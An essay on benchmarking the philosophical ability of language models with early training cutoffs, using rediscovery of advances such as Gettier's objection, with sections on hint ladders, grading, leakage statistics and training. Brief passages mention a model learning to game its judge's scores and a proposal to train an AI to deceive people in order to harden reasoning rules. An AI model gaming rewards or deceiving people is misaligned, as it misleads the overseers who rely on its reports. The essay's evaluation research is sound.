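In the 2020 survey of philosophers, roughly 28% of those who answered the question on the Sleeping Beauty problem favoured 1/3 and 19% favoured 1/2, while about half favoured neither. So a model should earn no credit for which answer it gives, just as it should earn none for which boxes it chooses in Newcomb's problem. This holds even though seven current models agree on 1/3. The problem's date is also unclear. Arnold Zuboff had the idea in unpublished work in the 1980s, and the 1997 paper that introduced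 the absent-minded driver contains a version of it.

A tester could still ask a model with an early enough cutoff for the best argument for each answer. The model would get credit for Elga's argument or an equivalent one, for Lewis's point about evidence, and for seeing that the second view leads to 2/3 on Monday. It could also work out break-even prices for bets. If Beauty can buy a ticket that pays £1 for heads every time she wakes, she breaks even over many runs at about 33p a ticket. If she can buy only one ticket per run, the break-even price is 50p. These figures are uncontroversial, but they are simple enough that a model would deserve little credit for them alone.

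A better question connects the two puzzles. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty once if the coin lands heads and on 1,000 successive days if it lands tails, and she then learns it is the first day. If she reasons as Lewis does, she should now be 1000/1001 sure of heads, the same figure as in the doomsday argument. If she reasons as Elga does, she should favour tails by 1,000 to 1 on waking and return to even odds when she learns the day, as in the reply to the doomsday argument. A tester could give a model both puzzles without these calculations and ask whether a person can consistently answer 1/3 in the original Sleeping Beauty puzzle and still accept the doomsday argument. Some philosophers think so, because Beauty was certain to wake, whereas nobody was certain to be born. A model that found both the parallel and this way of resisting it would have shown some philosophical ability, whichever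 answers it preferred.

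## How should the problem be posed and the answer graded?

A prompt that mentions luck reveals most of Gettier's idea, but one that asks only "What is knowledge?" may produce many sensible answers that are nowhere near it. A tester can avoid both problems by using a series of prompts, each revealing more than the last, and reporting how much help the model needed. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans proposed giving hints, and Wolf wants benchmarks that reward general proposals "based on tiny hints".

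### A ladder of hints

For a model with a cutoff at the end of 1962, every prompt on the ladder could start with the same sentence: "Some philosophers say that a man knows something if it is true, he believes it, and he has good grounds for believing it." The tester then adds one of the following.

| What the tester adds | What this gives away | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|
| "Examine this account of knowledge." | The account is worth examining | The model found the flaw among many other things it could have discussed |
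| "Are these three conditions enough?" | Where to look | The model saw that the conditions fall short, and why |
| "Describe a man who meets all three conditions but does not know." | The account fails, and an imagined case can show it | The model can build a counterexample to order |
| "Describe a man with good grounds for a true belief that is true only by luck." | Why the account fails | The model can turn a diagnosis into a case |
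| Gettier's story of Smith and Jones, then "Does Smith know, and why?" | Everything except the verdict and the reason | The model can follow the example |

The prompt "Examine this account" comes closest to what Gettier did, because it leaves the model free to discuss other questions, such as whether knowledge requires belief or how good the grounds have to be. But the tester still gives a hint by choosing the account, as BACON's programmers did by choosing its columns of data. The tester could remove that hint by mixing the account with nine other definitions from the period and asking which ones fail.

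Asking for a man who meets the conditions for knowledge but doesn't know implies that one could exist. A model trained to follow instructions may try to describe one whether or not it has found a flaw in the definition. The tester should therefore make the same request about a sound definition, such as "a grandmother is the mother of a parent". If the model confidently describes a parent's mother who isn't a grandmother, it is following the prompt without examining the definition.

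The prompt that mentions luck is nearly a request for Russell's stopped-clock example, which was in print by 1948. To pass, a model only has to repeat the example and add that the man had good reason to trust the clock. That shows wide reading and one small step of original reasoning. The question about Smith is a control, since a model that can't follow the case when it is presented in full is too weak for the test.

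Each prompt needs many runs, each in a fresh conversation so that no hint carries over. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time when the tester says "Examine this account" and 64% of the time when the tester mentions luck. The hint doubled the success rate six times, so it reduced the surprisal of success by six bits. This figure depends on the model as well as the hint, but it roughly shows how much of the discovery the tester contributed.

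A prompt can hint at the answer by accident. To check for this, a tester could show the prompt to people who have never studied philosophy and ask what answer they think the tester wants. If most of them say it has something to do with luck, the wording needs to change. Their attempts at the question would also provide a human baseline.

### Reading Gettier into a vague answer

Suppose the model replies, "A man may hold the truth, and hold it with good reason, only as a gambler holds a winning card." A grader who knows Gettier's paper will probably think of the paper's example of Smith and the ten coins, and give the model credit. But the answer may mean only that good reasons fall short of proof, which philosophers had said for centuries before Gettier.

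Cooper and colleagues had this trouble when they rated objections to philosophical arguments for their 2025 dataset. Some vague objections pointed towards a good one that was obvious to the rater. Language models sometimes made a correct point, apparently by accident, then showed in the next sentences that they hadn't understood it. The raters disagreed about how much credit such an objection deserved.

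One suggestion is to use positions where a good objection has to convey a lot of information, because a reader is then less likely to mistake vague text for a sophisticated argument. Gettier's idea is a poor target by that standard, since it fits into one sentence. The cancellation in the doomsday argument is a better target, because a model has to show that two factors cancel whatever the totals are, which is hard to do by accident.

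It also helps to follow up by asking the model to describe the man in detail, and then to change one fact so that he does know. A model that has understood the problem can have Jones get the job, which makes Smith's belief true for the reason Smith thinks it is. A model that has only written fluently about gamblers will probably change something irrelevant.

Nearly every philosopher who could grade the test already knows Gettier's cases, and might read his idea into an answer that doesn't contain it. To prevent this, the grading can be divided between two people. A reader who has never heard of Gettier summarises the answer in two or three sentences, stating its conclusion and any case that supports it. A specialist then grades the summary without seeing the original answer. A reader with no training may miss a real insight, so a second reader should summarise each answer independently.

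Hiding who wrote an answer is harder. The raters in Cooper and colleagues' project could not see where an objection came from but could often tell when a language model had written it. A vintage model's prose would be just as easy to spot among modern essays. The tester could instead mix the model's answers with passages by Ayer, Malcolm and other writers of the period. Graders would then have to consider the reasoning in each passage, and the tester could see whether they were crediting human authors with ideas those authors never had.

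### Criteria fixed in advance

Graders should agree on what counts as a pass before they see any answers, or they may adjust the standard to fit a promising answer. For Gettier, they could require a particular case in which someone has a true belief and good grounds for it, and an explanation of why the person still doesn't know. The explanation has to connect the lack of knowledge to the way the belief came to be true.

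Graders can first try these criteria on old texts. Gettier's first case should pass. Russell's clock should receive partial credit, because Russell never pointed out that the man's belief was justified. If graders give the clock full marks, their criteria are too loose, because they have credited Russell with the discovery fifteen years before Gettier published it.

Strict criteria create the opposite danger, that graders will reject a good answer because it isn't Gettier's. For example, a woman holds one of the million tickets in a fair lottery. She believes, purely because of the odds, that her ticket will lose, and she is right. Many philosophers think she didn't know that it would lose. If so, this is a counterexample to the same definition, although she hasn't inferred anything from a false belief. The experiment on recent AI safety papers had a similar flaw, because its grading gave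 no credit for a sensible experiment that the original researchers hadn't run.

Graders could therefore sort answers into those with Gettier's structure, those that refute the account some other way, and those that fail. They would have to judge for themselves whether an unfamiliar refutation works, which the use of a historical target was meant to avoid. The tester should report the two kinds of success separately, so that readers who distrust the graders' judgment can ignore the second kind.

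Testers can also check the graders with decoys, which are ideas that philosophers once took seriously and later gave up, such as the pre-war view that knowing excludes believing. The tester gives graders a list of ideas to look for, including the real target and a few decoys, without saying which is which. A grader who finds every idea on the list in the same vague answer is reading too much into it. This works best with graders from outside the field, because an epistemologist would recognise the target.

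Decoys can test the model too. In 1970 Stalnaker proposed a view about the probability of conditionals, which Lewis refuted in 1976. A tester could ask a model with a 1969 cutoff how probable "if A, then B" is. Proposing Stalnaker's view would not count much against the model, since Stalnaker made the same mistake. But if a model reaches ideas that failed as often as ideas that lasted, and defends both with equal confidence, it may be good at guessing what philosophers will say next but bad at telling whether they are right.

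Even careful graders need time. In a trial with 52 objections, four to six of Cooper and colleagues' raters first worked alone and then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours. They were told to change a rating only because of the argument, not because others disagreed. The discussion reduced all but three of the large disagreements to a difference of 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Raters disagreed most often because they interpreted a text differently. A second look by one person also helped. Emery Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123 on the researchers' measure of error, and rechecking them before the discussion reduced this to 0.077.

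### One success in many tries

A model can attempt the same problem as often as the tester likes. If it has a 1% chance of finding Gettier's objection on each independent try, the chance that it finds the objection at least once in 64 tries is

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47

or 47%. With 100 tries it is 63%. A report that "the model rediscovered Gettier's objection" might therefore describe a model that missed it 99 times out of 100.

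If a model gets many attempts at a problem, it matters who picks out the good answer. When Levine and colleagues gave vintage models Python problems, they counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. This is a fair measure for programming, because a computer can run all 100 programs and keep one that works. No such check exists for 100 objections to a definition of knowledge. A grader who has to find Gettier's case among 99 bad objections has made part of the discovery.

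Most philosophers discard their worst ideas before publishing, and a tester can ask the model to do the same. After the model has made 64 tries, a fresh copy of it reads all the answers and picks the one that raises the most serious difficulty for the account. A copy that picked at random would be right 1% of the time on average, the same as a single try, and one that always recognised the best answer would be right 47% of the time. Where the model's score falls between these two figures measures how well it recognises a good objection, which is a large part of being good at philosophy.

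The tester would need to repeat this with, say, 50 batches of 64 answers, or 3,200 answers in total. Cooper and colleagues needed five to fifteen minutes for a short objection, and at that rate grading every answer would take about 270 to 800 hours. Grading only the 50 picks would take at most 13 hours, but the tester would also have to grade a random sample of the other answers to estimate how often a single try succeeds.

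### Ten targets are very few

Giving a model more tries at each target doesn't make up for having too few targets. If a model reaches 3 out of 10 targets, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on targets of this kind runs from roughly 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would reach three or more of the ten about one time in forty, and a model with a true rate of 65% would reach three or fewer about as often. So the result could come from a model that nearly always fails or one that usually succeeds.

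Running the ten targets another thousand times would show more precisely how the model does on those ten, but not how it would do on others. With 40 targets and 12 successes, the interval would narrow to roughly 17% to 47%. Philosophers probably don't agree on 40 suitable advances with clear dates.

Comparing two models on the same targets is a little easier, because the difficulty of each target is the same for both. But if one model reaches three targets and the other reaches those three plus three more, the difference could still be chance. If two equally good models differed on three targets, all three would favour the same model a quarter of the time. The ladder of hints helps distinguish the models, since two that both fail at "Examine this account" may need very different amounts of help.

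### Surprisal as a second measure

A tester can also measure the probability a model assigns to the historical text. This needs no grader, and it works on models without post-training, which can't answer questions reliably. It might also detect partial understanding in a model that would never produce the idea.

Levine and colleagues have used surprisal to study how well their model predicts history. Across nearly 5,000 event descriptions from a *New York Times* feature, surprisal rose after the model's cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

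The total surprisal of a text is a nearly useless measure of how surprising its philosophical idea is. Gettier's paper has about 5,500 characters, so its total would be about 6,600 bits at 1.2 bits per character, which is roughly TypewriterLM's average for events before its cutoff. An idea that the model has a 1% chance of producing would account for fewer than seven of those bits. The rest would come from Gettier's choice of names, sentences and examples, among the many ways he could have made the same point.

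A more sensitive method compares two endings to the same story. The tester gives the model Gettier's case of Smith and Jones and measures the probability of "Smith does not know" and of "Smith knows". The names and style are the same in both, so their effects mostly cancel out. But the model may prefer one phrase regardless of the story, so the tester repeats the comparison with a version in which Jones gets the job and Smith's belief is true for the reason he thinks it is. If the odds of "does not know" against "knows" are eight times higher (three bits) in Gettier's version than in this one, the model has responded to the luck in the story.

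The tester can then add a hint, such as "a man may be right by luck", and measure again. If the preference appears only with the hint, the model can apply the idea once somebody supplies it. Even a strong preference without the hint would show only that the model can recognise Gettier's verdict in a finished case, which is far easier than inventing the case.

Surprisal is also a poor measure of originality. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) compared surprisal from 16 language models with judgments of metaphors' novelty and found only moderate correlations. A false or garbled claim can be as surprising as a brilliant one. Low surprisal may mean that the idea was already circulating at the cutoff, or that it leaked into the training data.

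Dividing by a modern model's surprisal, as Liu did with Qing history, would help with passages that are hard for any model. It could mislead with a famous paper, because the modern model may have memorised the text and would then predict it far too easily. The tester would have to write a new version of the argument in the language of the period and give it to both models.

### Tests that need no historical answer

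Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measure philosophical ability in different ways. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks into one score from 0 (random guessing) to 100.

LMCA, an expanded version of the 2025 dataset, has 60% of the weight in the index. It contains 560 short texts that each defend a position, 1,461 arguments against them, and 2,140 expert ratings of those arguments. The model being tested rates the same arguments. Its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Because the experts are not perfectly consistent, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal judge to score about 85.

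ACCoRD, which has 20% of the weight in the index, checks whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. For example, one copy of a model gives the probability of A and another gives the probability of A and B together, which can't be higher. Language models wrote nearly 14,000 such checks, and the researchers approved 567 of them for use.

The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve copies or predictions of the decision-maker. Oesterheld wrote most of them and Emery Cooper checked them all. According to Epoch AI, random guessing would score 40%. Another 130 questions are about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and these don't count towards the score because people disagree on the answers.

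With an ideal score of 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two, the ceiling for the index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The leading developers' scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's questions correctly, so that benchmark can hardly distinguish the best models any more. It would still be a good control for a test on decision theory, because a modern comparison model that fails it probably can't follow the updateless argument either.

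The index has a great advantage over a rediscovery test because it has many more questions. A margin of 2.1 points is much more informative than an interval from 7% to 65%. Researchers can also run the index on the strongest current models, whatever those models have read. LMCA also measures the ability to evaluate other people's arguments on many subjects, which a model could lack even if it had made one great discovery.

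But for LMCA, a model rates arguments that someone else has written, so it could match the experts perfectly without thinking of any objection itself. A rediscovery test requires the model to think of the objection. As with the 2025 dataset, the score also rewards a model for sharing the raters' blind spots. Cooper and colleagues have also had models write new arguments, which another model rates after reading existing ones with their ratings. They hope to add this task to the index. It comes closer to rediscovery, although the model that rates the arguments may well recognise any famous objection.

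ACCoRD raises a different difficulty, because *Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether anyone should expect a language model's beliefs to be consistent. People contradict one another, so a model that accurately captures their writing will contain contradictions, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to believe something to a certain degree. This is a reasonable objection to calling the model irrational, but Cooper and colleagues need only a weaker claim. If a model assigns a probability of 90% to rain and 60% to no rain, at least one figure is wrong, and a user has reason to distrust both.

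But consistency doesn't guarantee insight. In 1962 a philosopher could accept the justified-true-belief account of knowledge and give consistent answers to every question anyone had thought to ask. Gettier thought of a new question, to which the account implied an answer that most philosophers could not accept. A rediscovery test measures whether a model can find such a question, whereas ACCoRD measures whether the model's views fit together.

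Some benchmarks test the steps between a principle and a conclusion. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve leading models could take a moral principle, identify what matters in a situation and reason to a verdict. Applying a principle well is useful and fairly easy to check, but a model can do it without evaluating whether the principle is sound.

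### Asking philosophers to judge new work

The most direct alternative is to have an AI write new philosophy and let philosophers judge it. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell, of the National University of Singapore, are running the first AI Philosophy Competition, with funding from Forethought. Each entrant may submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic. An AI must write most of each essay, though with some human guidance allowed, and entrants must explain how they produced it. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods.

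The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Kenny Easwaran. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) calls the panel good but says it leans towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where language models might be expected to do better. If so, a win for an essay in formal epistemology, which studies belief with mathematical tools, would be weak evidence of AI's ability in moral philosophy.

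The competition measures whether today's best systems can write philosophy that experts find valuable now, which no rediscovery test can do. It covers unsettled questions and takes into account the writing, structure and choice of topic, which a rediscovery test deliberately ignores. But the judges know they are reading AI-assisted work, and they can't know which arguments will survive twenty years of criticism. An entrant could also generate a thousand essays and submit the best three, so the required explanation of methods is important. If entrants say how many drafts they discarded and who chose which essays to submit, readers can work out how much of the philosophical judgment was human.

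Another design would compare AI work directly with human work. In the forecasting question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, judges consider an AI's idea alongside ideas from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that vary in how interesting they are. The judges also read a summary of earlier views so they can tell how original the AI's idea is. The AI may have any amount of prompting, but the prompts can't contain ideas from the same subfield. That rule would also suit a rediscovery test. Graders could then rank a vintage model's objection to an account of knowledge among objections that people published at the time.

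Journals already provide a test of this kind. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, describes how *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. He compares his role to "a heavy-handed supervisor". He narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. The publication is good evidence that a model can help produce work of professional quality. But it would rank near the bottom of the ladder as a test of discovery, because Goldstein gave Claude the thesis at the start.

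## What would success or failure show?

A vintage model might produce Gettier's objection because it reasons well, because a stray footnote about the objection got into its training data, or by luck. A success is good evidence of philosophical ability only if a model without that ability would rarely succeed. Nobody has measured how often such a model would succeed, so the percentages below are only illustrative.

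### How far one result should move a tester

Suppose a tester is 20% confident that a model can make advances like Gettier's by its own reasoning. Suppose also that a model with this ability would pass the test 50% of the time, and a model without it 10% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes's rule gives

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56

so the tester should now be 56% confident. A leak gives models without the ability another way to pass. If it raises their pass rate to 40%, and models with the ability still pass half the time, a pass raises the tester's confidence only to 24%.

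A real leak would probably help able models too. If it gave the answer away in a third of tests and otherwise had no effect, able models would pass 67% of the time and the others 40%.

| | Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| Leak helps only models without the ability | 50% | 40% | 24% | 17% |
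| Leak gives the answer away in a third of tests | 67% | 40% | 29% | 12% |

A leak that sometimes gives away the answer makes a pass much less informative, but a failure remains equally strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. For example, if the leak gives away the answer a third of the time, it removes a third of the failures both among models that have the ability and among models that lack it, so the ratio between their failure rates stays the same.

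With no leak, passes on three independent targets would raise the tester's confidence that the model has philosophical ability from 20% to 97%. If leaks made the pass rates 50% for capable models and 40% for incapable ones, it would take eight passes in a row to provide stronger evidence than one pass without a leak. The targets may also not be independent, since one misdated run of a journal could leak several of them.

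A pass rate of 50% may also be far too high. The justified-true-belief definition was in fashion from about 1947, but Gettier's objection didn't appear until 1963, so a model as able as a typical philosopher of the 1950s might pass only 2% of the time. A hard target like this is better for showing that a model has the ability. If a model without the ability would pass 0.1% of the time, a pass would raise the tester's confidence from 20% to 83%, while a failure would barely lower it. An easy target is better for showing that a model lacks the ability. If models with the ability passed 90% of the time and those without it 50%, a pass would raise confidence only to 31%, but a failure would lower it to 5%.

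Hard targets are also the most vulnerable to leaks. With pass rates of 2% and 0.1%, a 1% chance that the answer has leaked cuts the tester's confidence after a pass from 83% to about 40%. No existing test of a cutoff can rule out a chance that small.

### From a rediscovery to philosophical ability

Even a pass with no leaked knowledge of the advance can be weaker evidence of philosophical ability than it seems. The idea may have been easy to reach from existing work, which is likely when several people published it within a few years of one another. The view the model rediscovered may also be false, even though philosophers came to accept it.

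Carlsmith explains why this second worry is hard to remove. He uses "conceptual research" for work that neither experiments nor formal methods can easily evaluate. This excludes Einstein's theories, because astronomers could check their predictions. It includes forecasts about the distant future, though people can at least grade old forecasts to see which ways of reasoning did well. Philosophers never get even this feedback. Researchers can find out where philosophers reached a consensus, but that doesn't show that the consensus is right, and Carlsmith says that points of consensus "feel much less like 'ground truth'".

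Logical positivism shows the danger of choosing a target that philosophers later reject. Its central principle was that a sentence has factual meaning only if some observation could count for or against it. A sympathetic tester in 1940 might have made this principle a target, and a model that reached it from older text would have passed. Most philosophers later gave the principle up, partly because it seems to fail its own standard. Bentham's Bulldog lists the falsity of positivism among the things philosophers now plausibly know. Some of today's targets could also be rejected, though this is much less likely for a theorem than for a theory of meaning.

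For some questions, however, finding what people would come to accept may be the ability we want. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to do parts of philosophy, especially ethics, and he wants AIs to extend human concepts in ways humans would endorse on reflection. His main example is manipulation. A very capable AI might know that a person will give different answers to a question depending on how it words the question. It then has to decide which wordings are manipulative, in situations that ordinary human practice doesn't cover. It can't just ask the person, because the wording of that request could also be manipulative.

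A rediscovery test measures this ability better than it measures access to timeless truths, but still imperfectly. It relies on what philosophers did accept, under the influence of fashion and the job market as well as argument, and they might have accepted something else after better reflection. Carlsmith also allows that different people might reach different conclusions on reflection, in which case a test based on English-language journals measures agreement with one group.

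He also separates the capability to do philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to gain the capability by default and thinks it will be harder to ensure that they use it. A rediscovery test mostly measures capability, since the tester asks the model to examine a definition. A model that passes may still fail to notice philosophical questions in ordinary use, when nobody points them out. For example, if a company asks an AI to write renewal letters to elderly customers, the AI has to notice for itself that some effective letters are manipulative.

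### What a failure can mean

A model can fail because it is small, because its training text is full of transcription errors, or because its post-training taught it to give conventional answers. It can also fail by giving a different, possibly better, answer. For example, it might object that the doomsday argument's conclusion depends on the choice of reference class. That objection is serious, but a grader looking for the cancellation would mark it as a failure.

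Suppose a position has nine sound objections, all equally easy to find, and a model finds one of them 90% of the time. It will find the historical one only 10% of the time, which is the pass rate assumed above for a model with no ability. This problem is greatest for loose positions that are open to many objections, and small for a question like Turing's, where the other successful definitions of the period turned out to be equivalent.

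The failure of a single vintage model is also very weak evidence about the strongest current models, because they are far more capable. A pattern of failures could be more informative. Suppose a model reaches scientific targets from the same decade, follows Gettier's argument when someone explains it in period language, and writes competent objections to other definitions, but never finds the philosophical targets. The model's size and the quality of its training text would then be poor explanations for the failure. The remaining explanations would be that the philosophical targets were harder, that the training text contained too little philosophy, or that philosophy needs something the model lacks.

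### From settled questions to open ones

People who want AI to help with philosophy want it to work on open questions, such as whether an AI system can be conscious. They can't grade its answers to those questions, so they would have to trust the model because of how it reasons. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, and a record of rediscoveries could be part of the evidence that a model reasons well.

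A model could rediscover every famous counterexample of the twentieth century and still be no better than a good graduate student on free will. The test uses an unusual sample of questions, because most of those that can serve as targets are about whether some definition or principle fails, while many open questions need a positive theory. Open questions may also have stayed open because the methods that settled the others don't work on them.

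A partial check is whether success falls as targets get harder, using the time each discovery took as a rough measure of difficulty. The reply to the doomsday argument was published about three years after the argument. Causal decision theory came about nine years after Nozick's paper, Gettier's counterexamples about sixteen years after the definition of knowledge they target became popular, and Arrow's theorem 165 years after Condorcet's paradox. If a model found the first two easily but never found the others, we shouldn't expect much from it on a problem that philosophers have failed to solve since Plato. If it did equally well on all four, there would be some reason for hope. But a long delay may only mean that few people were looking, and four targets are too few to establish a trend.

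### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

Carl Shulman described a more ambitious plan in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He would choose principles of reasoning by their record on questions whose answers can be checked. The plan starts from a method Anthropic uses to train its models, in which developers write principles in plain language and a model judges whether an answer follows them. Shulman would use principles of good reasoning, which might include asking whether you would reach the same conclusion if it favoured the other political party, or stating a hypothesis before looking at the data.

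Researchers would prefer a small, simple set of principles, since a long enough list of rules could just contain the answers. Before relying on the best rules, they would train an AI to follow those rules while deceiving people, and tighten the rules until the AI could no longer deceive them.

Shulman has some evidence that rules of this kind matter, although it concerns experiments and not philosophical arguments. He says that only about half of the results in prestigious scientific journals may hold up when other researchers repeat the work. Some journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. He reports that those studies hold up about as well as their statistics imply they should, which is a large improvement from one simple rule.

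He would also use a form of rediscovery to test the rules, asking whether an AI that follows them could forecast quantum mechanics from the data available in 1900. This would show whether the rules work when the evidence is far from decisive. But experiments eventually settled that question, so success would leave open whether the rules also work on questions that no experiment will ever settle.

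In Bentham's Bulldog's version of the plan, the competing AIs differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, how they rank theoretical virtues such as simplicity, and whether they trust judgments about particular cases more than general principles. Bentham's Bulldog raises the objection that being right about morality may require starting with the right intuitions. If so, an AI could reason perfectly from bad intuitions and end up with a consistent set of false beliefs.

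The contest may also fail to detect the differences that matter most. Suppose two AIs are equally good at mathematics and forecasting, but one trusts the intuition that a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five, and the other trusts utilitarianism. Trusting either one doesn't help an AI forecast an election or prove a theorem, so the two will tie on the checkable questions even though they disagree about ethics.

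Bentham's Bulldog replies that training a superintelligence might also give it accurate intuitions. Many human errors come from biases, such as caring too little about the size of a problem because large numbers are hard to picture, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't share them. Researchers could also combine the views of the best-scoring AIs. This is a good answer when the false intuition comes from a known bias, but it doesn't help with the surgeon case, because people disagree about whether that intuition is a bias or an insight.

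There is still little evidence about whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes that most work using automatically checked rewards to train models to reason also tests them on automatically checkable tasks.

Settled philosophical questions could help fill this gap. In a discussion of the post on Forethought's site, one participant suggested also requiring the AIs to correctly answer unverifiable questions where we are already confident of the answer. Another replied that we can judge a method by whether its norms are plausible in themselves, not only by extrapolating from labelled examples. They added that labelling a philosophical answer "right" already assumes some view about how to do philosophy. We assume little when we apply that label to Lewis's proof about conditionals, which anyone can check with a die, but much more when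 we apply it to a claim about what makes a life go well.

Researchers could test this fairly easily, because a single vintage model could follow each set of principles in turn. They would rank the sets by how well the model does on checkable questions and by how many philosophical targets it reaches, then compare the two rankings. If the rankings agree, that would be evidence that the same ways of reasoning work well for checkable questions and at least some philosophical ones. The main problem is that a modern researcher would write the principles and could include later philosophical advances in them. For example, "Test every definition against an imaginary case" would give a pre-war model much of what Gettier learned from Malcolm, even though it looks like neutral advice.

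### Flaws that nobody points out

When a model's output describes a flaw in a theory, a philosopher can check whether the flaw is real, but a report that the theory looks sound gives them nothing to check. So even if all of a model's criticisms are correct, it might miss most of a theory's flaws. For example, a model in 1960 could have produced a hundred valid criticisms of theories of knowledge without including Gettier's.

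A rediscovery test can measure how often a model misses flaws, because the tester already knows of at least one flaw in the theory being examined. Suppose a model finds six of ten flaws that people later found in old theories, and never reports a flaw that isn't there. If it is equally good at finding flaws that nobody has noticed yet, then its finding nothing in a new theory is evidence against such a flaw. If the theory had a 50% chance of containing one before the model examined it, the chance would fall to 29%.

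The flaws that people have already found are probably the easier ones, at least for a model that learned to reason from human writing. If a theory has a 50% chance of containing an undiscovered flaw, and the model would notice only one in ten such flaws, then its finding none lowers the chance only to 47%. Testers cannot measure that detection rate. The test can support a more modest claim, that a model misses no more than able philosophers of the same period did. This may be enough for someone deciding whether to use the model as a colleague, but not for someone who plans to rely on the model's approval of a theory that no human can follow.

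### Rewarding a model for rediscoveries

A developer could also use past advances to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a question, each answer receives a score, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This has worked well for mathematics and programming, where software can score the answers. For philosophy, the score could measure how close an answer comes to the historical one.

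Researchers have tried this in science. In *GIANTS* (2026), a model reads two earlier papers and predicts the main insight of a later paper that built on them. Another model scores the prediction by its similarity to the real insight. The first model could learn to get higher scores from the judge without getting better at the task, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge during training and Gemini 3 Pro for the final evaluation. This guards against quirks of a single judge, but the two judges may well share some weaknesses, such as scoring vague answers too highly. The choice of the two papers also gives the model a large hint.

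*RLPR* (2025) describes a method that needs no judge. The reward is the probability the model assigns to a known correct answer, so the model learns to produce reasoning that makes this answer more likely. This would be awkward to apply to philosophy. If the known answer is Gettier's paper, most of the reward will depend on predicting the names and wording he used. If the answer is only the claim that a justified true belief is not always knowledge, the model can make it more likely by stating early on that definitions usually fail.

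The scarcity of targets is an even bigger problem for training than for testing. Shulman points out that a program can learn from millions of games of Go, whereas history contains very few large, independent events. Training on them might teach a capable AI to apply its intelligence to forecasting, but he doubts that it could build the underlying ability. He also warns that training on one answer can give away another. For example, an AI rewarded for correct forecasts about quantum mechanics has learned something about whether nuclear weapons exist. Similarly, rewarding a model for rediscovering Gödel's theorems would spoil Turing's problem as a test, because Turing's proof builds on Gödel's work.

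Training also makes small leaks more harmful. A model with a faint memory of Gettier's paper might reproduce the argument once in a thousand attempts. Each time, it gets the full reward, and training makes the memory easier to recall. The model would then appear to be getting better at philosophy because it was recalling the argument more often.

Even with no leaks, a model may learn the form of an accepted advance without the judgment behind it. Most usable targets are refutations, and many refutations describe an ingenious imaginary case. A model rewarded for reproducing these would learn that the accepted view is wrong and that a strange coincidence will show it. On an open question, it would confidently produce one whether or not the accepted view was wrong. A developer could mix in sound definitions and penalise the model for attacking them, and also mix in ideas that philosophers later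 dropped and penalise it for proposing them. Carlsmith suggests different material, in which someone has to apply a principle to a new case while doing something else. He thinks this is more useful than the general theoretical arguments in most academic papers, and nearly all rediscovery targets come from such papers.

The developer would need to hold back some targets for testing. If there are ten and half go into training, a model that reaches three of the remaining five could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Ordinary journal exchanges could supply thousands more targets, each a published argument and the first objection to it. But few of those objections are settled, so the model would learn to predict what philosophers publish next, including objections they later abandon.
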